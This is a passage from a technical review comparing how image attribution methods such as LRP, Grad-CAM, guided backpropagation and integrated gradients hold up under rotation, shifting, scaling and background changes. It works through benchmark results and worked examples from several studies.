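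## Rotating, shifting and resizing the image: how attribution methods compare

Rotations, shifts and changes of size are the easiest transformations to test on photographs, because software can apply the same one to the picture and to its attribution map. Tětková and Hansen tested eight attribution methods this way on 500 pictures drawn at random from all ImageNet classes. They used three convolutional networks, ResNet-50, VGG16 and EfficientNetV2-S, but give detailed results only for ResNet-50 and describe the results for the other two as similar. They analysed only the pictures that the network classified correctly, 391 for ResNet-50.

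An attribution map should move with the picture when the picture is rotated, shifted or scaled. The test also changed brightness, hue and saturation, which should leave the map the same. Tětková and Hansen chose the range of each transformation so that the average probability of the right class fell by at least 10% at one end. For ResNet-50, this gave rotations of up to 18 degrees either way, shifts of up to 6% of the picture's side, and scaling factors from 0.89 to 1.11. They filled any gaps with black pixels, since other fillings made little difference in preliminary experiments, and compared the maps only over the area that both pictures shared.

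### Scores for eight methods

For each picture, Tětková and Hansen plotted two curves against the size of the transformation. One shows the Pearson correlation between the new map and the transformed original map. The other shows the probability of the right class, raised so that it equals 1 for the untransformed picture. The score is

S = area under the correlation curve / area under the probability curve,

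with both areas measured as a share of the largest possible area. If the correlation falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.6 at both ends of the range, and the probability from 1 to 0.9, then S = 0.8/0.95 = 0.84. A score below 1 means that the map is less stable than the prediction. Because the ranges are short, the denominator stays close to 1, so S is roughly the average correlation over the range.

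The table gives the scores for ResNet-50. The last column is the average of the three colour scores.

| Method | Rotation | Scaling | Translation | Colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.819 | 0.866 | 0.875 | 1.01 |
| LRP EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.796 | 0.834 | 0.792 | 1.00 |
| LRP EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.88 |
| LRP EpsilonGammaBox | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.532 | 0.77 |
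| Deconvolution | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.449 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.209 | 0.229 | 0.327 | 0.55 |
| Gradients | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.246 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.245 | 0.37 |

The standard errors are at most 0.007, so chance does not explain the large gaps. The methods rank in almost the same order for all three geometric transformations, and every method does worse on them than on colour changes.

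### Misaligned pixels

Part of this gap comes from rotating the original map, not from the network. Rotation mixes the scores of neighbouring pixels, which badly distorts a fine-grained map.

Take a map in which every pixel has an independent random score with variance σ², and shift it by half a pixel both sideways and downwards. Each new score is then the average of four old ones, (a + b + c + d)/4. Its variance is σ²/4, so its standard deviation is σ/2. Its covariance with a, one of the four, is also σ²/4. The correlation between the shifted map and the original is therefore

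(σ²/4) / (σ × σ/2) = 0.5.

The same shift barely affects a smooth map. If the map is a single bell-shaped blob with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, the correlation stays above 0.999.

Misalignment can't account for all of the gradient's poor result, so the gradients themselves must change a good deal between the two pictures. Colour changes need no realignment, yet they reduce the gradient's score to 0.42. In the random map, correct realignment with mixing lowers the correlation by at most half, since no new pixel is more than half a pixel from the nearest old one in either direction, but the drop from 0.42 to 0.127 is larger than that. Translation also lowers the gradient's score a lot, although a shift by a whole number of pixels requires no mixing.

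### Strides and aliasing

One reason is that the network samples its feature maps on a fixed grid. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second position. If a row of a feature map reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the layer keeps 0, 0, 0. If the image moves by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the layer keeps 1, 1, 1. The alternating pattern has become a uniform row whose value depends on where the grid falls. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, describe this effect, aliasing, as high-frequency parts of a signal becoming indistinguishable from low-frequency ones. They found that a classifier could in principle learn filters that prevent aliasing, but the one they examined did not do so in its intermediate layers.

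Aliasing can change the prediction as well as the map. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, showed that shifting an image by one pixel can drastically change a network's output. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) reports that the probability of a change in Azulay and Weiss's experiments was as high as 30%. The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before sampling, but Azulay and Weiss found that networks that did this still changed their top prediction in up to 20% of cases when the images were unlike the training data.

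Newer convolutional networks are more stable, but far from invariant. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested one of these, ConvNeXt, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The small version's predicted class stayed the same in 96.1% of cases after a one-pixel shift and in 92.8% after a nine-pixel shift. Under the most damaging of the nine-pixel shifts tested, only 75.2% of pictures kept their predicted class. Losses are greater for larger changes. In tests by Jiao and colleagues, a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 80.3% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, 75.8% on rescaled ones, 72.6% on shifted and cropped ones and 67.7% on rotated ones. Some of the changes in the maps must therefore come from changes in how the network processes the picture.

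Strides also leave a pattern in the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 16-by-16 image whose pixels are all equal and a 2-by-2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, applied with a stride of 2. Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the weights, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every block of four and 1 at the others. This pattern stays in place when an object moves one pixel to the right, so shifting the gradient map back to compare it with the original puts the two patterns out of alignment.

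ResNet-50 is an extreme case because some of its convolutions have a 1 by 1 filter and a stride of 2, as *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out. These convolutions read only one position in four, so only those positions receive gradient through that layer. Max-pooling adds to the problem because it sends the gradient only to the largest value in each window. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) measured how much of the gradient consists of fine detail and found a jump at each max-pooling layer. Gradients in networks with average pooling had much less fine detail.

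Networks can avoid the sampling problem by choosing which positions to keep based on the activations. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* proposes a method for this called adaptive polyphase sampling (APS). With a stride of 2, there are four possible grids, and the layer keeps the one with the strongest activations. When the image shifts, the chosen grid shifts with it, so the prediction stays the same for every whole-pixel shift that wraps around at the edges. A real camera rarely moves by a whole number of pixels, so *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) redesigns both the sampling and the nonlinear layers to keep the output unchanged under fractional shifts too. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests both approaches on a transformer. The version with adaptive sampling kept its prediction after every whole-pixel shift but after only 94.0% of half-pixel shifts, while the alias-free version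 kept it after 99.5% of whole-pixel shifts and 99.4% of half-pixel shifts.

If a classifier's prediction were unchanged by wraparound shifts of whole pixels, its gradient maps would shift exactly with the image, as the derivation for permutations in the previous section shows. Invariance to rotation or scaling would not guarantee that the maps rotate or scale exactly with the image.

Tětková and Hansen conclude that training on transformed pictures does not make the maps more stable. They trained two versions of each network from scratch, both on randomly cropped, resized and mirrored pictures. One version was also trained on pictures altered by TrivialAugment, which applies a random transformation, such as a rotation or a colour change, with a random strength. For changes in brightness, the two ResNet-50s had nearly the same scores. The comparison is a fair test for brightness and rotation,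 but a weaker one for shifts and scaling, because random cropping and resizing had already exposed both versions to them.

### Why discarding negative signals makes maps stable

The most stable methods in the table suppress negative signals on the way back through the network. The three LRP composites use the same rule for the last, fully connected layers and differ mainly in their rule for the convolutional layers. There, EpsilonPlusFlat counts only positive contributions, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat counts positive contributions twice and subtracts negative ones once, and EpsilonGammaBox merely increases positive weights by 25%. Their rotation scores fall in the same order (0.796, 0.691 and 0.480), and the plain gradient, which treats both signs alike, scores 0.127.

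Attribution methods that keep only positive signals are plausibly more stable under small rotations than methods that also count negative ones, because when the two nearly cancel, a small change in either can greatly change the net value. Suppose the positive signals that reach a pixel add up to 100 and the negative ones to −99, so the net value is 1. If a small rotation increases the positive signals by 1%, the net value doubles to 2, while the positive total rises only from 100 to 101.

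Guided backpropagation discards negative signals, but the network computes its score from the difference between positive and negative contributions. Suppose two units in the next layer each copy the strength of an edge, and the class score is 3 times the first unit minus 3 times the second. The score is then always zero, and the edge has no influence on it. The plain gradient correctly gives the edge 3 − 3 = 0. Guided backpropagation sets the signal of −3 to zero at the second unit's rectifier and gives the edge 3. It also gives 3 for a rival class with the weights −3 and 3, so the map marks the edge equally strongly for both classes, although neither score depends on it.

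In a full network, the first layer mostly contains filters for edges and patches of colour. Guided backpropagation passes a signal only through filters that respond to the image, and adds each filter's pattern to the explanation where that filter responded. With little cancellation in the layers above, the result is something like a line drawing of the image. Nie, Zhang and Patel's theoretical analysis describes this as partial image recovery. A line drawing of a car turns with the car, so the method does very well in a rotation test whether or not the classifier used those lines.

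Deconvolution is an even clearer case because it ignores whether a rectifier was active in the forward pass. In ResNet-50, the signal it sends back for a given class is therefore the same for every image until it reaches the only max-pooling layer, near the input, where it goes to whichever position had the largest value. In the table, deconvolution scores 0.99 for colour changes but only 0.434 for rotation, probably because its pattern comes mostly from the weights and strides, so it hardly changes with colour and does not turn with the object.

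Tětková and Hansen also tested faithfulness by pixel flipping, blackening up to 20% of each picture. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution did poorly. All three LRP composites combined good pixel-flipping scores with good stability. EpsilonPlusFlat also discards negative contributions, so some of its stability may be questionable for the same reason, but its map evidently locates pixels that the network's prediction depends on.

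### Diseased and damaged grain

ImageNet photographs usually show one prominent object. To test whether the results hold for very different images, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, repeated the experiment with images of single barley kernels on a masked background. They trained one small convolutional network to detect pink fusarium, a fungal infection that discolours the kernel, and another to detect skinned kernels, which have lost part of their husk. Both networks were about 96% accurate, and the tests used 389 and 383 correctly classified images, respectively.

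| Method | Fusarium: rotation | Fusarium: scaling | Fusarium: translation | Skinned: rotation | Skinned: scaling | Skinned: translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.704 | 0.819 | 0.653 | 0.718 | 0.701 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.630 | 0.710 | 0.660 | 0.485 | 0.445 | 0.557 |
| LRP EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.583 | 0.743 | 0.552 | 0.587 | 0.552 | 0.498 |
| LRP EpsilonGammaBox | 0.550 | 0.708 | 0.536 | 0.471 | 0.408 | 0.419 |
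| DeepLIFT | 0.515 | 0.710 | 0.499 | 0.415 | 0.363 | 0.373 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.444 | 0.692 | 0.418 | 0.448 | 0.405 | 0.429 |
| Deconvolution | 0.420 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.481 |
| Input times gradient | 0.408 | 0.623 | 0.398 | 0.405 | 0.345 | 0.422 |
| Gradients | 0.364 | 0.537 | 0.415 | 0.317 | 0.249 | 0.378 |

The methods rank in broadly the same order as on ImageNet. Ranking the eight methods common to both studies by rotation score gives a rank correlation with the ImageNet order of 0.93 for fusarium and 0.81 for skinned kernels. EpsilonPlusFlat is first or nearly tied for first in all six columns, while the plain gradient is last in four and second to last in the other two. Guided backpropagation no longer leads, and it falls well behind EpsilonPlusFlat for rotated or rescaled skinned kernels.

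The sizes of the scores are harder to compare. Tětková and colleagues again set each range by the drop in probability. Rotations went up to 40 degrees for fusarium, 8 for skinned kernels and 18 for ImageNet, although they describe the ranges as close to those for ImageNet. The gradient's rotation score for fusarium, 0.364, is nearly three times its ImageNet score, despite the wider range. The smaller network, the plain background or the simpler task could be responsible.

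The grain study also reports scores for LIME and SHAP, but they match the gradient's to three decimal places in every column, for both kinds of damage. This is most likely a copying error, since LIME and SHAP score whole segments and would be very unlikely to match a pixel-level method so exactly. The study reports no geometric results for occlusion. It therefore provides no usable evidence on how perturbation methods respond to rotation, scaling or shifts.

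The case against guided backpropagation depends partly on how the colour channels are combined. Many attribution methods give each pixel three scores, one per channel, which must be reduced to one. When Tětková and colleagues averaged the channels, guided backpropagation got a pixel-flipping score of 0.100 for fusarium, compared with 0.697 for the plain gradient and 0.446 for EpsilonPlusFlat. When they used the root mean square instead, which ignores the sign, guided backpropagation rose to 0.432, the best of all the methods, while the gradient fell to 0.307. For skinned kernels, guided backpropagation and the gradient were about equal with either choice. A low pixel-flipping score is therefore weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than the way the method works, since a score of 3 for an edge that doesn't affect the class score would be misleading however the channels were combined.

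Stability under rotation was also a poor guide to stability under small random perturbations. In both grain tests, guided backpropagation had the second-worst Average-Sensitivity (lower is better), at 12.2 for fusarium and 4.3 for skinned kernels, compared with 1.4 and 1.8 for EpsilonPlusFlat.

### Grad-CAM and the COSE score

Neither of these studies gives geometric scores for Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods for convolutional networks. Daroya and colleagues compared it with six other methods, including Grad-CAM++, BlurIG and Guided IG. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that also uses second derivatives. BlurIG is a form of integrated gradients that goes from a blurred picture to the sharp one instead of starting from black. Guided IG also starts from a baseline but changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first.

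Their score has two parts. For consistency, they take all the transformed pictures that kept their predicted class, undo the transformation on the map and compute its structural similarity (SSIM) to the original map:

consistency = average of SSIM(e(x), T⁻¹e(Tx)).

Changes of colour or sharpness need no undoing. For sensitivity, they take the cases in which the prediction did change and average the dissimilarity, 1 − SSIM. These include transformed pictures that got a new class, and also unchanged pictures that the same network classified differently at an earlier stage of its training. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

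COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity).

A method that produces the same map for every image has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. A method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.5 has a COSE of 0.64.

The geometric transformations were rotations of up to 135 degrees, shifts of up to 32 pixels and reflections, but not scaling. Daroya and colleagues trained all the networks on the same transformations so that the test images would not be of an unfamiliar kind. They used five datasets, CIFAR-10, Caltech101 (everyday objects), CUB200 (200 bird species), EuroSAT (satellite images) and Oxford102 (flowers). They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, each with supervised and self-supervised pre-training.

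In the next table, the columns for the two convolutional networks are plain averages over the five collections. The last column is the published overall score, which includes the transformers.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | All networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5% | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| BlurIG | 60.7% | 59.3% | 63.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 54.3% | 61.4% | 61.3% |
| LIME | 58.0% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
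| SmoothGrad | 53.7% | 56.5% | 57.9% |
| Guided IG | 50.6% | 55.7% | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9% | 63.4% | 54.6% |

Grad-CAM had the best score in 65% of the combinations of network and data, followed by BlurIG with 22.5%. But Grad-CAM's overall lead was only 1.4 percentage points, and BlurIG was ahead on ResNet-50. The main reason was Grad-CAM's low score on CUB200 with ResNet-50, 44.0% compared with 60.1% for integrated gradients. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM marks areas too large to show the small details that distinguish bird species. BlurIG also beat Grad-CAM on Caltech101 with ResNet-50, by 65.8% to 61.9%, although those pictures don't require such fine distinctions.

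The results for Grad-CAM++ show why the second part of the score is useful. For one rotated photograph of a bird, its consistency was 0.92, compared with 0.89 for Grad-CAM and 0.47 for integrated gradients. In another example, its maps for the untrained and fully trained networks differed by only 0.38, compared with 0.69 for Grad-CAM and 0.82 for integrated gradients. A map that changes little with training is of little use as an explanation, even if it rotates consistently with the image.

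The size of Grad-CAM's lead depends on the similarity measure. With rank correlation instead of SSIM, Grad-CAM's score rose from 64.7% to 77.8% and LIME's from 60.1% to 66.9%, while the other methods changed by less than two points. Daroya and colleagues take this as confirmation that Grad-CAM is best. It also shows that changing the similarity measure can shift a method's score by much more than the original difference between the first two methods.

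Averaged over all methods, the scores hardly depended on how far the image was rotated or shifted. This may be because grainy maps lose most of their similarity once they are slightly misaligned, so larger rotations or shifts reduce it little further. But the average also includes smooth maps, and Daroya and colleagues did not test this explanation.

These results can't be merged with those of Tětková and Hansen into a single ranking, because the two studies share only one method, integrated gradients, which came sixth of eight in one and third of seven in the other. Neither study shows whether Grad-CAM or LRP is more stable under rotation. COSE scores also don't measure geometric stability alone, because they cover colour changes, blurring and networks at different stages of training. A direct comparison would require running Grad-CAM, LRP and guided backpropagation on the same network and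 the same rotated images, with all maps blurred to the same degree.

Two more recent benchmarks measure robustness to small perturbations of the input, so they do not fill this gap. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compared methods on three collections of remote-sensing images. Under added noise, Grad-CAM was the most stable method on two collections and occlusion was the most stable on the third. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) covers convolutional networks and transformers and measures robustness by Max-Sensitivity. Given guided backpropagation's results on the grain images, such scores cannot replace a rotation test.

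*Does Explainability Transfer?* points to a weakness in another test that also affects tests of rotation and scaling. The benchmark checks whether the highest point of a map lies inside the box around the object. Because the object usually covers a large area in the middle of the picture, any compact map centred on the frame passes nearly every time, and Grad-CAM reached the maximum score of 1.00 on some networks. A round blob in the centre also looks the same after any rotation about the centre and almost the same after a small change of scale, so it would appear nearly perfectly stable even if it had no connection with the object. Comparing the maps of different pictures would expose this. If a rotated car's map resembles an unrelated dog's map as closely as it resembles the upright car's, the high correlation reflects where photographers place their subjects.

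## Changing the background behind an object

A map that marks the sky behind an aeroplane is right if the network's score for "aeroplane" depends on the sky, and wrong if the score would be just as high above a runway. The map alone doesn't show which is the case, so a change of background raises the separate questions of whether the network uses the background and whether the map reflects that use correctly.

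Putting the same aeroplane on many backgrounds and recording the network's score shows how the background affects that score. Judging an explanation map is harder, because it requires pictures for which the researcher already knows what the map should highlight. Several groups have built such pictures.

### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut out ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each object was a third to half the size of the scene and appeared at a random position. They made 1,000 pictures for each pair of object and scene kinds. They trained one ResNet-50 on this collection, called BAM, to name the object and another to name the scene.

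| Classifier | Object in scene | Object on grey | Scene without object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on object labels | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Trained on scene labels | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives about 10% accuracy. The object must therefore matter much more to the object classifier than to the scene classifier, and a good explanation method should show this difference for the same picture. Checking for the difference doesn't require knowing how important any single pixel is.

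To compute the model contrast score, Yang and Kim rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, average it over the object's pixels in all correctly classified pictures, and subtract the scene classifier's average from the object classifier's. A method that highlights the dog's outline equally strongly for both classifiers scores 0.

TCAV scored highest, closely followed by Grad-CAM, with SmoothGrad third. TCAV produces no map, so Yang and Kim compared its scores for the object as a concept. They took examples with and without a dog from the same kinds of scene, which should keep the background out of the concept vector. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly differed between networks and kept marking the edges of the dog, as expected of a method that partly reconstructs the image.

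A finer version of the test used ten scene classifiers. Yang and Kim pasted a dog only into bamboo forests for the first classifier, into two kinds of scene for the second, and so on up to all ten. The more kinds of scene the dog appears in, the less it helps to identify any of them, until it is useless in the last classifier. Removing the dog from bamboo forest images reduced accuracy from 97% to 78% for the first classifier but only from 95% to 93% for the last. TCAV and Grad-CAM tracked these losses most closely.

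However, the losses stayed between 14 and 21 percentage points when the dog appeared in up to six kinds of scene and almost disappeared from seven onwards, so they did not shrink gradually. The test therefore shows that a method can distinguish a cue that matters from one that doesn't, but not that it can grade cues of intermediate importance.

Two other scores need only one network. The input dependence rate is the share of pictures in which the scene classifier's map gives the pasted object less importance than the piece of scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, and a randomly chosen region gives about 50%. For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim computed a visible, dog-like patch that leaves the network's class scores almost unchanged, and counted how often the map changed by less than 10% there. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the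 patch much more importance than the original scenery in over 80% of pictures. Yang and Kim suspect that integrated gradients and input times gradient do this because they multiply by pixel values, which a conspicuous patch changes a lot.

The input independence rate is the weakest of the three scores. Equal class scores do not prove that the network ignores the patch, because the computation may have found a dog whose pixels add as much to the score as they take away, and a map that marks such a dog is correct. A method that returns the same map for every picture would also get a perfect rate, and the plain gradient did well on this rate but had a low model contrast score.

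### Rendered birds with removable backgrounds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured what the network uses in each picture. They rendered 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, among randomly placed background objects. Because software draws the whole scene, it can redraw the scene without the tail or one of the background objects, leaving no black patch. The 50,000 training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a bird redrawn without its tail resembles pictures the network was trained on.

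One of their scores, background independence, describes only the network. It is the share of background objects whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%. Another, distractibility, describes the explanation. Hesse and colleagues remove each background object and each part of the bird in turn and call it unimportant if the class score falls by less than 5%. The explanation marks an object or part if it places at least a certain share of its total attribution there. The score is

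D = 1 − average of (unimportant items that the explanation marks / all unimportant items).

If eight items in a picture are unimportant and the map marks two of them, that picture contributes 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, so a high score is good despite the name. But the procedure can miss objects that the network uses. If two background objects provide the same evidence, removing either one may change little, so both count as unimportant.

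The overall ranking combines distractibility with tests of whether the explanation includes the important parts, ranks them correctly and changes with the class. Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Among the methods that work with different kinds of network, integrated gradients had the best average. LIME found the important parts about as well but ranked them poorly, and Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss some. The order also depended on the network, with RISE and input times gradient, for example, changing places between networks.

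The size of the targets probably explains much of this apparent contradiction with BAM, where Grad-CAM was among the best methods and integrated gradients was not. Grad-CAM's blob of a few coarse cells can cover a pasted dog that fills a third of the frame, but it can't separate a beak from an eye. Hesse and colleagues also suggest this reason for Grad-CAM's omissions. In addition, BAM checks only whether a map marks unimportant regions, whereas *FunnyBirds* also penalizes a map for leaving out important ones.

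The network ProtoPNet classifies a picture by comparing patches of it with stored patches from the training data, and presents the matching patches as its explanation. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches from pictures of birds and found that 26.3% lay entirely in the background. They attribute this to poor localization.

*FunnyBirds* also tested photographs as backgrounds, but the networks learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. *FunnyBirds* is therefore good for detecting maps that mark a background the network does not use, but much less useful for detecting maps that miss a background the network relies on.

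### Planted background cues

To test for that error, researchers train a network on images in which the background predicts the class. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) did this in two ways. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes one collection, in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. A network can label such pictures correctly from the background alone, so its accuracy on similar pictures does not reveal the fault.

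In the other collection, each dog breed had its own background. Adebayo and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on it and tested whether attribution maps helped people reject the defective network. The type of map made a statistically significant difference (p < 0.0001).

A later paper co-written by Adebayo, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), accepts that attribution maps can confirm a planted cue that the user already suspects. It found them ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the cue was a blurred background. Blur is hard to detect this way because a map can mark the grass behind a dog without showing that the network relies on the blur rather than the grass. The maps also raised false alarms for networks that did not use the cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion,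 arguing that some methods may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) compares two versions of integrated gradients on a network that has learned to associate aeroplanes with blue sky. Ordinary integrated gradients marked both the aeroplane and the sky, while SG-IG-SQ, which adds noise and squares the scores, marked the sky. SG-IG-SQ also did better in the paper's faithfulness tests on a network with a planted cue.

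However, a map that marks both the aeroplane and the sky may be correct. If every aeroplane in the training data has blue sky behind it, the network can learn to use either or both. A planted background cue guarantees that the background is enough to identify the class, but the network may still use the object. Testing this requires putting the aeroplane in a bamboo forest, and the dog that was paired with the bamboo forest against the sky, then checking whether the predicted label matches the object or the background.

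### New backgrounds for ordinary photographs

With ordinary photographs and ready-made networks, nobody knows the correct map. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues therefore measured two things: how much accuracy a network loses when the background changes, and how much of the attribution map lies outside the object. If A is the map and M is a mask with the value 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the two shares of the map are

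object share = Σ(A × M) / ΣA

background share = Σ(A × (1 − M)) / ΣA,

where the sums run over all pixels. The two shares add up to 1. They are hard to interpret if the map has negative scores. With a total of +3 on the object and −2 on the background, for example, the shares are 3 and −2.

The formula also does not account for area. Suppose the object fills a quarter of the picture and gets 60% of the attribution. The background's 40% is spread over three times as many pixels, so the average object pixel scores 4.5 times as high as the average background pixel. In a uniform map, the background's share would be 75%.

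Their main collection, ImageNet-9, groups 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones and shows each object on several backgrounds: the original, plain black, and backgrounds from another picture of the same class, a random class or the next class in a fixed order. They kept the 3,602 pictures in which the background covered more than 30% of the frame. They also degraded the original background with fog, snow, blur, noise or pixelation while leaving the object unchanged.

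| Network | Original | Black | Same class | Random class | Next class | Average loss, degraded background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.9% | 88.1% | 89.6% | 83.8% | 82.1% | 2.5 points |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-9 | 95.8% | 84.5% | 90.7% | 76.2% | 72.2% | 5.4 points |
| ResNet-101 | 96.9% | 91.0% | 91.4% | 86.1% | 84.8% | 2.3 points |
| EfficientNet | 95.4% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 76.8% | 74.1% | 3.7 points |
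| ViT (a transformer) | 96.5% | 84.9% | 89.3% | 83.7% | 82.5% | 2.2 points |

Accuracy falls by between 5 and 9 points even when the new background comes from the same class, perhaps because pasting leaves unnatural edges and mismatched lighting. Only part of the loss is therefore evidence that the networks use the background to identify the class. Comparing the same-class and random-class columns gives a better measure of this, since both contain pasted objects. The columns differ by 5.8 points for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.5 for the one trained on ImageNet-9, so the second network depends much more on having a suitable background.

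The maps are consistent with this. Adhikari and colleagues used Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, guided backpropagation, ScoreCAM and FullGrad. ScoreCAM weights each feature map by the class score the network gives the picture when it is masked with that map, and FullGrad combines gradients from all layers. With ScoreCAM, the background share was above 60% on every version of ImageNet-9 for the network trained on that collection, and below 40% for the ordinary ResNet-50. This is good evidence that ScoreCAM can reveal a large difference in background use, though it comes from a single pair of networks.

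The background share was also higher in misclassified pictures than in correctly classified ones, by about 20% on ImageNet-9 and 10% with degraded backgrounds. Adhikari and colleagues conclude that background use and misclassification are closely linked. But they computed every map for the network's top prediction, so the maps of misclassified pictures show evidence for the wrong class. If a dog on a background from a bird photograph is labeled "bird", the evidence for "bird" is unlikely to come from the dog. Part of the difference may therefore come from mapping the wrong class. Computing a second map for the correct class of each misclassified picture would show how much.

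Among correctly classified pictures, the background share barely changed from one background to another. Adhikari and colleagues think this shows that the methods fail to recognise irrelevant backgrounds. A simpler explanation is that in most pictures that keep the right label on an unsuitable background, the network relied on the object anyway, so a faithful map should change little for those pictures.

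### Attribution on black backgrounds

For objects on a plain black background, Adhikari and colleagues expected almost no attribution outside the object, but over 30% fell on the background. Replacing the black with noise or an average colour made little difference, and the result held for both convolutional networks and transformers.

They conclude that the methods wrongly assign importance to irrelevant pixels, which they compare to suppressor variables. A suppressor variable is statistically unrelated to the label but helps a model remove noise from another variable. For example, if x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone, the best prediction is x₁ − x₂, which depends on x₂ even though x₂ alone carries no information about the label. An attribution method that marks x₂ as important is faithful to the model, so this comparison does not show that the maps are wrong.

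The coarseness of the maps could account for part of the result. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM enlarge a small grid from a late layer, so scores from cells on the object's edge spread into the black area. This would explain why the choice of fill made so little difference. But spreading should affect small objects more, and Adhikari and colleagues found similar background shares for small and large objects. Guided backpropagation works at the pixel level, so a high background share for that method would need another explanation.

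An explanation map may mark pixels in a black background because the network uses the object's outline. Blacking out the background removes the scenery but leaves the silhouette of a dog or a ship visible. An edge-detecting filter's response depends on the pixels on both sides of the edge, and making the black side lighter would weaken the edge. If the network uses the outline, the black pixels next to it do affect the score, and a map that marks them is correct. Filling the background with noise or an average colour also keeps the outline.

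A simple experiment could separate these explanations. If the enlarged map spreads beyond the object, or if the network uses the object's outline, most of the background attribution should lie close to the object. Changing the colour of only a narrow band around the object should alter the class score if the network uses the outline, but not if the map merely spreads into that area. Attribution far from the object, on pixels that can change without affecting the score, would support the interpretation of Adhikari and colleagues. Their average shares do not distinguish attribution near the object from attribution far from it.

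The black background may also affect the network's output, since the network in Picard and colleagues' tests did not treat blank pictures as blank. Integrated gradients with a black baseline always give a black background a share of zero, whether or not the network uses the outline, so a share of zero would prove little.

### Noise in the background

Adding noise is a gentler way to measure how much a network depends on each part of the picture. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built a collection called RIVAL10, with about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes and a mask for every object. They added random noise either to the object alone or to the background alone, at seven strengths and ten times at each. If F is the accuracy with noise on the object, B the accuracy with noise on the background and m the average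 of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (B − F) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m)).

The RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that noise on the object reduces accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest possible gap between B and F given their average. With B = 90% and F = 70%, the gap is 0.2 and the largest possible gap is 0.4, so the RFS is 0.5. With B = 60% and F = 40%, the gap is the same but the largest possible gap is 1, so the RFS is only 0.2.

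Networks differed greatly on this measure, although all were over 90% accurate on clean pictures. ResNets trained on pictures altered to cause errors (adversarial training) had the lowest values. SimCLR, which learns without class labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, had the next lowest.

The Grad-CAM maps did not show these differences. Moayeri and colleagues kept the parts of each map above half of its maximum and measured their overlap with the object, defined as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The average overlap was similar for all the networks. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that attribution maps may not fully show what a network is sensitive to.

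Sensitivity to background noise doesn't quite measure how much a network uses the background, because noise can also create false signals in an area the network normally ignores. But Moayeri and colleagues also replaced the backgrounds with grey, and the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR again lost the most accuracy, so the differences between networks are probably real. The problem may lie more with the overlap score than with Grad-CAM itself, because the score discards everything below 0.5. Two maps with the same peak on the object then look identical, even if one has background scores of 0.45 and the other has none. The background share that Adhikari and colleagues use would distinguish them.

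Grad-CAM was more useful for comparing classes, because its overlap with the object varied much more between classes than between networks. Moayeri and colleagues searched for pictures in which Grad-CAM focused least on the object, and found maps that marked water behind ships and twigs around birds. For ships, the maps agree with the noise test, in which the networks were often more sensitive to noise in the background than on the object.

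### The choice of fill colour

Occlusion, LIME and similar methods must fill in the pixels they hide, so they change the background themselves. If white supports "ibex", perhaps because many training images show ibexes in snow, then a white fill adds evidence for the class being explained.

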